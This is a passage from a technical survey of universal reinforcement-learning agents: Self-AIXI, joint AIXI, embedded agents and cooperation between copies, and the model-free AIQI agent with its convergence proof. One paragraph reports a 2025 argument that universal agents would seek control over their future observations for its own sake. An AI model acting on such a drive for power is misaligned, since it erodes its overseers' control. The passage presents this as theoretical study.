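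Wyeth and colleagues solved the problem of self-prediction with the oracle-computable class, which contains an element ζ that dominates every member of the class. With a suitable environment mixture, a program with access to the reflective oracle can estimate, to any precision, the value of taking an action and then following ζ. It can then query the oracle to choose between two actions, as it does for a best response. The resulting policy is therefore in the class, so ζ dominates it and the agent learns to predict itself.

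This construction guarantees the first assumption of the convergence theorem but not the second. Meulemans and colleagues' counterexample works with any oracle, including a reflective one. A self-predictor in the oracle-computable class has consistent beliefs about its own policy, but for some universal machines it never acts as well as AIXI.

In *Universal AI Maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) interpret one term in the theory of Self-AIXI as a form of empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future observations. They argue that universal agents would seek control for its own sake as well as for the reward it brings. Their result that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI holds only under certain conditions.

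### One prior over actions and percepts

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself and about its environment are independent, so its actions give it no evidence about the environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct way to connect these beliefs. Their agent, joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts, as if a single program generated both. It predicts each percept from the history and the latest action, and plans optimally with these predictions.

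Suppose the prior gives equal weight to two programs. The first takes action α 90 per cent of the time and β otherwise, and always gives a reward of 1. The second takes α 10 per cent of the time and β otherwise, and always gives a reward of 0. The reward does not depend on the action in either program. But if the agent takes α, the weight of the first program rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and if it takes β, the weight falls to 0.1. The agent therefore expects a reward of 0.9 from α and 0.1 from β. An agent that updated only on percepts would expect 0.5 from either action.

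Joint AIXI thus follows a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the highest expected utility when the action itself is treated as evidence about the world. AIXI and Self-AIXI instead follow causal decision theory, which considers only an action's effects.

Joint AIXI's policy isn't lower semicomputable, so the true history may come from outside the class that its prior covers. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. In their example, the environment returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. They use a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, which shows that Solomonoff's prior can fail to learn that every second bit repeats the one before. As a result, on some action sequences the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct reward repeatedly falls noticeably below 1, and the probability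 of the whole reward sequence goes to zero in the limit. If the probability of the correct reward is 0.9 at 100 of the steps, for example, the probability of the whole sequence is already below 0.00003.

AIXI's usual prior can't fail in this way, because it dominates the copying environment whatever actions the agent takes. The joint prior therefore doesn't dominate AIXI's prior. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's prior doesn't dominate the joint prior either.

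Normalising the joint prior, so that its forecasts at each step sum to 1, removes the problem for deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the probability of the correct percept then converges to 1 for every sequence of actions, as long as the percepts never stop. The original failure in the copying environment must therefore occur only because the prior keeps assigning some probability to no reward arriving, rather than to the wrong reward. Whether normalisation also works for random environments is an open question, but Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

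They also describe a compromise mixture, which takes the environment part of each joint program and updates its weight only on percepts. This mixture dominates both the joint prior's forecasts and AIXI's usual prior, so it learns the copying environment whatever actions the agent takes.

The negative result depends on an adversary, but Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce the sequences on which its predictions fail. Nobody knows whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

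### Agents inside a universe

Meulemans and colleagues developed a general theory of agents with joint priors. They call a rule that generates both the actions and the percepts a universe, written λ, and the mixture over universes ρ. Taking action a changes the weight of each universe:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

A percept then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. An embedded Bayes-optimal agent can plan any number of steps ahead using the forecasts ρ(e | h, a). For these forecasts to be defined, ρ must give every finite history a positive probability, a condition the paper calls a grain of uncertainty. The condition holds if the mixture ρ includes a universe that generates all actions and percepts at random.

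If the prior weight of every universe is the product of a weight for its policy and a weight for its environment, the agent behaves exactly like a standard Bayes-optimal one. It can behave differently only if its beliefs about itself and its environment are connected. Meulemans and colleagues argue that these beliefs should be connected because agents often resemble one another, as when several AI systems derive from the same model.

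Such a connection can speed up learning. Suppose the environment contains another agent with the same policy, and this policy takes 100 bits to describe. A prior that treats the two policies as independent uses 200 bits to describe them, which adds about 139 nats to the bound on its total log loss. A joint prior can describe the policy just once, which lowers this to little more than 69 nats. These are only upper bounds, and Meulemans and colleagues note cases where strongly connected beliefs give exactly the same forecasts as independent ones. But the joint forecasts are never worse when averaged over all universes, weighted by the joint prior. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that Solomonoff priors over universes always connect policy and environment, whichever universal machine defines them.

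### Cooperation between copies

The consequences are clearest in a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents. The rewards, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are 2/3 each if both cooperate and 1/3 each if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 1, and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so a causal agent defects. An evidential agent that is certain it faces a copy of itself expects 2/3 from cooperating and 1/3 from defecting, so it cooperates.

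Meulemans and colleagues show how agents could learn that they are copies. Two identical agents play repeatedly and care only about the next reward. Each starts by assigning a probability of 0.1 to the other being a copy and 0.9 to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior. Both defect at first because the evidence that they are copies is too weak. Since they always make the same choice, each round raises the probability they assign to being copies.

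Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far. The posterior probability of facing a copy is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9m)

Cooperating is better when this exceeds 1/2, which happens once m falls below 1/9, and the agents then cooperate forever. But if the policies that always defect against a defector have a total prior weight of at least 1/9, m never falls below 1/9 and the agents defect forever. Whether they cooperate therefore depends entirely on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple universes favours cooperation, because a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents.

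### Equilibria between embedded agents

No Nash equilibrium of the one-round prisoner's dilemma includes cooperation, so Meulemans and colleagues define new kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is an evidential best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything that actually happens. Two agents can cooperate in such an equilibrium if each believes that the other will cooperate if and only if it does itself. Nothing they observe contradicts these beliefs, because neither ever defects.

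An embedded equilibrium also requires all agents to use the same publicly known probabilities to judge what a deviation would reveal about the others. Every embedded equilibrium is a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria produce behaviour that no embedded equilibrium does. For Kalai and Lehrer's players, by contrast, every subjective equilibrium of a repeated game leads to the same play as some Nash equilibrium.

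In repeated games with known rewards, embedded Bayes-optimal agents converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium if their priors have a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. If they all share a mixture ρ, their play also comes close to an embedded equilibrium. In general environments, the agents' private histories are correlated, and the theorem gives only a correlated version of the subjective equilibrium.

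The result for general environments is weak because, for any environment and any deterministic policies, some dogmatic beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. Convergence therefore means that the agents' beliefs fit what they observe, but not that the agents act well.

General environments also blur the difference between embedded and ordinary agents. An ordinary Bayesian agent can learn to cooperate with a copy of itself by believing that the environment copies its actions. That belief is causally wrong, but the agent's predictions are correct as long as the two agents keep making the same choice.

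### Planning depth and the oracle

These theorems assume a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy this assumption in two ways. The first extends the class built on reflective oracles from policies and environments to whole universes. The second uses a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers queries about the forecasts of ρ, a mixture over programs that can query the same oracle.

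Unlike a reflective oracle, the new oracle never has to divide missing probability among the possible outputs. But every agent must use the same prior, and a program must fix the maximum number of oracle calls before it computes each output bit. Planning with an unlimited horizon can take infinitely many calls, so these agents can only approximate it, though they can plan further ahead and more accurately as time passes.

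The conditions for convergence depend on how far ahead the agents plan. All the results in the table also assume a grain of uncertainty.

| Planning depth | Condition besides a grain of truth | Class that supplies the grain of truth |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Off-policy assumption and two further dominance conditions | Reflective oracle |
| Growing without limit, with errors going to zero | None | Reflective universal inductor |
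| Unlimited | None | Reflective oracle |

The result for fixed depth depends on an assumption that fails for some universal machines, and Meulemans and colleagues say that proving the assumption for specific classes is an open problem. An agent whose planning depth grows doesn't need the assumption, because it uses its self-model only for an increasingly distant future, which discounting makes negligible. But it loses much of the saving in planning that motivated Self-AIXI.

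In a 2025 post, *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth proposed an agent much like the one with unlimited depth. The agent makes evidential decisions using a Solomonoff-style prior over programs that have access to a reflective oracle. This avoids the difficulty with joint AIXI, because the agent's policy is computable with the oracle. If the environment is also computable with it, the true history comes from a universe in the class, and there is no reason to treat the agent's own actions as if an adversary chose them.

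The agent can still have a dogmatic prior, since evidential reasoning doesn't force it to test its beliefs about actions it never takes. It also has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter call the main limitation of AIXI with a reflective oracle because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat opportunities to improve its own program.

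## Learning action values directly, with a repaired proof, 2026

Self-AIXI avoids most of AIXI's search through future actions, but it still needs a model of its environment. Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free: the agent learns how good its actions are without learning to predict its next observation. Researchers had long asked whether a model-free agent could come close to optimal in general environments. In August 2026, at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Kim and Lee published a proof that one can. Their agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), applies Bayesian prediction to its own future rewards. Their method also repairs the convergence proof for Self-AIXI, if the agent sometimes acts at random.

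### Predicting returns

The H-step return at step t is the discounted sum of the next H rewards:

R = (1 − γ) · (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(H−1) · rₜ₊H₋₁)

AIQI rounds this number down to a multiple of 1/M, so only M different returns are possible. With γ = 0.9, H = 3 and rewards of 1, 0 and 1, the return is 0.1 · (1 + 0.81) = 0.181, which rounds down to 0.18 when M = 100.

A return-predictor is a rule that gives the probability of each rounded return after each history and action. AIQI has a prior over a class of return-predictors and updates it by Bayes' rule as it learns its actual returns. At each step it computes the mean predicted return for each action. With probability τ it picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest mean.

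The return after an action depends on what the agent does next, so AIQI estimates the value of each action followed by its own future behaviour. Self-AIXI calculates this kind of value from a model of itself and a model of the environment, whereas AIQI estimates it from past returns without simulating anything. Kim and Lee classify AIQI as Monte Carlo control, the most primitive kind of model-free learning.

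### Returns arrive late

A sequence predictor normally sees each symbol before predicting the next one, but an agent predicting returns doesn't see each return in time. With H = 66, the return for step 999 depends on rewards up to step 1,064, so at step 1,000 the agent doesn't yet know that return or the 64 before it.

AIQI therefore inserts a return into the history only at every Nth step, where N is at least H. With N = 104, the predictor for step 1,000 uses the returns for steps 896, 792, 688 and so on. The return for step 896 depends on rewards up to step 961, all of which AIQI has received by step 1,000. A different predictor handles step 1,001, using the returns for steps 897, 793 and so on. AIQI needs 104 such predictors, one for each position in the cycle. Each predictor can use every past action and percept but updates its weights on only one return in 104.

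Setting N equal to H would be enough to run the agent, but the proof needs a larger N because it uses predictions the agent would make after further, hypothetical steps. For example, if the agent is at step 1,000 and the proof uses its prediction at step 1,038, the latest return in that predictor's sequence is for step 934. That return depends on rewards up to step 999, which are all available. At step 1,039, one reward would be missing. The proof can therefore use predictions up to N − H = 38 steps ahead.

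### Accurate predictions after a deviation

The proof assumes a grain of truth, meaning that in every environment of the class, AIQI gives positive weight to a return-predictor that matches the true probabilities of its returns. This creates the usual circularity, since the returns depend on AIQI's policy and the policy depends on the predictors. Kim and Lee satisfy the assumption by fixing a reflective oracle and using all return-predictors and environments computable with it.

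The mixture of return-predictors therefore dominates the true return-predictor. Kim and Lee combine the mixture's predicted returns with the true probabilities of actions and percepts to get a distribution over whole histories with returns inserted. This distribution dominates the true one, so by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event goes to zero.

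Merging alone says little about actions the agent hardly ever takes, because an event with a tiny probability can have badly wrong consequences without affecting the total much. The random actions put a floor under these probabilities. With two actions and τ = 0.001, each action has a probability of at least 0.0005 at every step. Once the largest difference has fallen to 0.000001, the predicted probabilities of the returns after either action can be wrong by a total of at most

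2 · 0.000001 / 0.0005 = 0.004

For a deviation of two actions, we divide by 0.0005² instead, which gives a useless bound of 8. But the difference keeps shrinking, so for a deviation of any fixed length, the bound eventually becomes useful.

### A chain of one-step gaps

The one-step gap δ(h) is how much the agent would gain after history h by taking the best action now and following its own policy afterwards. AIQI takes the action with the highest estimated value, so its one-step gap is at most twice the largest error in its estimates, plus 2τ for the random actions.

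Let Δ(h) be the total gap, the difference between the best possible value and the agent's own. Kim and Lee prove that

Δ(h) ≤ δ(h) + γ · (expected Δ after taking action a)

where a is the action that would gain the most if the agent behaved optimally from the next step on. The agent may almost never take this action. At this point Catt and colleagues had to assume that the gap after such an action isn't much larger than the gap after the agent's own choice.

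Kim and Lee instead apply the inequality again to the gap on the right-hand side, and keep going for L steps:

Δ(h) ≤ δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … + γ^(L−1) · δ_(L−1) + γ^L

Here δₖ is the expected one-step gap after k steps of the deviation. The last term appears because a gap between two values cannot exceed 1. For γ = 0.9 and L = 39, this term is 0.016. Discounting makes the distant future after a deviation negligible, so the proof needs no assumption about how well the agent behaves then. The other terms concern deviations of at most 38 steps, for which the random actions guarantee that the predictions become accurate.

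Wyeth (2025) had already criticized the old assumption in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, writing that it "essentially assumes the conclusion". His example is an agent that wants to reach another island and swims well, but isn't sure that it would swim once it was in the water. It would rather stay where it is than drown, so it never jumps in and never finds out. The assumption amounts to the agent knowing in advance that it would swim. An agent that occasionally acts at random will eventually jump in and can learn from its own behaviour.

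Wyeth tried to replace the assumption with a condition on how much the agent trusts itself, but later marked his theorem as broken because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. In a footnote to the same post, he observed that the merging argument works if every action has a fixed chance of being taken. Kim and Lee use a chain of inequalities to extend that argument to near-optimality over the whole future.

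### The numbers for one case

Suppose we want AIQI to end up within ε = 0.1 of the best possible value, with γ = 0.9. The proof divides the allowed gap into five equal parts of 0.02.

| Source of the gap | What keeps it below 0.02 |
|---|---|
| Rounding of the returns | At least 1,000 levels |
| Rewards beyond the H-step return | H = 66 |
| Random actions | A rate τ of at most 0.001 |
| What is left after the chain of inequalities | N of at least 104 |
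| Errors of the return-predictors | Enough experience |

The third row, for example, comes from a loss of at most 2τ = 0.002 in each one-step gap. Adding up these losses with discounting multiplies the bound by 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

Nobody knows how much experience is enough for the last row. With two actions, a particular sequence of 39 actions can have a probability as low as 0.0005³⁹, about 2 × 10⁻¹²⁹. The proof therefore requires the largest difference between predicted and true probabilities to fall below about 5 × 10⁻¹³⁰. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees that this happens in finite time, but gives no rate. AIQI may do well long before then.

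The tolerance ε is also fixed in advance. Since AIQI never stops taking some random actions, it doesn't become exactly optimal, and a smaller ε requires new settings. The model-based agent Inq has the stronger guarantee that its shortfall goes to zero. Both results need a bounded effective horizon. Kim and Lee extend theirs from geometric discounting to any weights that fall at least geometrically fast, which excludes weights such as 1/t².

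### Near-Bayes-optimal for every prior

With suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually stays within ε of the best possible value in every environment of the class, with probability 1. AIQI can achieve this because it randomises, whereas no deterministic policy can do so for ε below 1/4 in the class of deterministic computable environments.

Kim and Lee deduce that AIQI also comes within ε of Bayes-optimality. For any mixture ξ over the class, the agent's shortfall in ξ after any history is at most the average of its shortfalls in the individual environments, weighted by their posterior probabilities. These probabilities converge as the history grows. With probability 1, the agent's shortfall eventually drops to ε or less in every environment whose posterior probability doesn't go to zero. Finitely many of those environments have almost all the posterior probability, so the average can't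 stay above ε.

AIQI itself doesn't use ξ. The result holds for every choice of positive prior weights at once, including the dogmatic priors under which AIXI never departs from some poor policy. It holds even under these priors because AIQI sooner or later departs from that policy by accident. It then either lands in the hell that the prior predicted, where no policy can do any better, or sees a percept that rules the hell out. In both cases, the predicted hell no longer affects which policy is optimal.

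Near-Bayes-optimality in this sense doesn't protect the agent from traps. In the earlier example, A gives a reward of 0.6, and the first use of B leads to a reward of 1 forever with probability 0.3 and 0 forever otherwise. Suppose AIQI takes A except when it acts at random, so that it takes B with probability 0.0005 at each step. At γ = 0.9, its expected value under the prior is 0.5985, just below the Bayes-optimal 0.6. But the probability that it has tried B within 10,000 steps is above 99 per cent, and in 70 per cent of the cases where it does, it gets no reward from then on. This risk barely lowers the discounted value because, at any given moment before the agent tries B, the first use of B is probably far in the future.

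### Learning from someone else's history

If some policy can learn to act optimally from the history that another policy produces, AIXI can do so too. AIQI lacks this property because it would learn the value of actions under the other policy's behaviour.

In a talk in March 2026, Yegon Kim illustrated this with a small decision tree. An episode consists of two actions, and the only reward comes at the end:

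| First action | Second action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Either | 0.1 |

Suppose the policy that AIQI observes follows a 0 with a 1 only 5 per cent of the time. Episodes that start with 0 then give an average reward of 0.05, and those that start with 1 give 0.1. AIQI learns these averages correctly. When it takes over, it starts with 1 and gets 0.1, although it could have got 1. AIXI would learn how the reward depends on both actions and would play 0, then 1.

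AIQI wouldn't make this mistake with a long enough history of its own. After each accidental 0, it would learn that a second action of 1 yields more reward and would nearly always take it. Episodes starting with 0 would soon yield close to 1 on average, and AIQI would switch to them. It could recover in the same way after taking over, but the self-optimising property requires a nearly optimal value from the moment the agent takes control. The published proof extends the example to episodes of any length of two or more steps, so a longer return horizon doesn't help.

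In the same talk, Kim mentioned temporal-difference learning as future work related to this property. In that method, an agent updates its estimate for one step using its estimate for the next step, without waiting for the whole return.

### Self-AIXI with random actions

The same argument works for Self-AIXI if it also takes a random action with probability τ at every step. The policy class must contain the resulting policy, and Wyeth and colleagues' construction with a reflective oracle can provide such a class. The agent's combined forecasts of its actions and percepts then merge with the truth, and the random actions make these forecasts accurate for deviations too. Actions and percepts arrive without delay, so Self-AIXI needs neither inserted returns nor a limit on the length of the deviations. We can make the chain of inequalities as long as we like, and in the limit the only remaining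 error is 2τ/(1 − γ), which comes from the random actions. For τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.02.

The repaired result goes further than the original theorem, which was mainly about performance under the agent's own beliefs. With random actions, Self-AIXI comes close to the best possible value in the true environment, which AIXI may never do. Those actions also expose it to the dangers of exploration that AIXI avoids.

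The counterexample by Meulemans and colleagues still stands, because it concerns a Self-AIXI that never acts at random. In an earlier example, action A always gives 0.6, while B gives 0 the first time and 1 on each consecutive repeat. Without random actions, the agent avoids B forever because it doubts that it would keep choosing B. With τ = 0.001, an agent that prefers A still takes B about once in 2,000 steps. If the policy class contains the agent's new, randomising policy, the agent learns from these random choices what it does after B, and its value eventually stays within about 0.02 of the best possible.

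### Several AIQI agents

AIQI's theorem also applies when the environment contains other agents. If each agent has a grain of truth for the environment that the others create, then with probability 1 they are all within ε of a best response from some step on, and so form an ε-Nash equilibrium. They don't need to know the rules of the game. The earlier theorem for Thompson sampling covers every ε > 0 at once, but only shows that the probability of being within ε of equilibrium tends to 1.

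Kim and Lee's definition of AIQI has a small flaw, because it lets the agent break ties between actions by a fixed rule. With such a rule, each player in Matching Pennies with τ = 0.001 would show one particular side with probability 0.9995 at every step, and a best response to that would win almost every time. Both players can't win almost every time, so at least one is far from a best response, and the grain-of-truth assumption must be false. Breaking ties at random with the oracle, as Kim and Lee allow for Self-AIXI, removes the contradiction. The rest of the proof doesn't depend on how the agent breaks ties.

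### Approximations and experiments

The theorem covers exact Bayesian mixtures, which a program can only approximate for large classes. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) studies agents that plan with an approximate model of their environment. He doesn't discuss AIQI, but the difficulty with rare actions is similar. Suppose the model's expected log loss over an episode is 0.001 bits above that of the ideal mixture, measured on the behaviour that produced its training data. For a policy that reaches no situation more than twice as often as the training behaviour did, the error in the predicted value is at most 0.026. If the policy relies on a single action that the training behaviour took with probability 0.0005, it can reach some situations 2,000 times as often, and the bound rises to 0.83, which is almost no guarantee. Occasional random actions during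 training keep this ratio finite, but predicting the value of a long deviation from the training behaviour still requires an extremely accurate model.

Kim and Lee tested a version of AIQI that predicts returns with context trees, which the Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI uses to predict percepts. They ran both agents eight times each on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and a 4 × 4 grid. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time in all three. It chooses actions much faster because it doesn't search, and its runs lasted 100,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for the AIXI approximation. On the grid, Kim and Lee cut the AIXI approximation's simulated futures to 40 per decision to keep the running time manageable. They note that the AIXI approximation can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation.

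These runs don't test the theorem. They used N = H, which leaves no room for the hypothetical deviations in the proof, and only 9 or 13 levels of return. Random actions were also far more common, falling from 99.9 per cent of all actions towards 1 per cent. The results do suggest that the extra steps between returns matter more for the proof than for the agent.

An independent developer has since reproduced the speed advantage. Noah (2026), in *Even better Open-source AIT Software*, reports that his version of AIQI runs 5 to 10 times as many steps per second as his version of the AIXI approximation. He does not compare the rewards the two agents earned.
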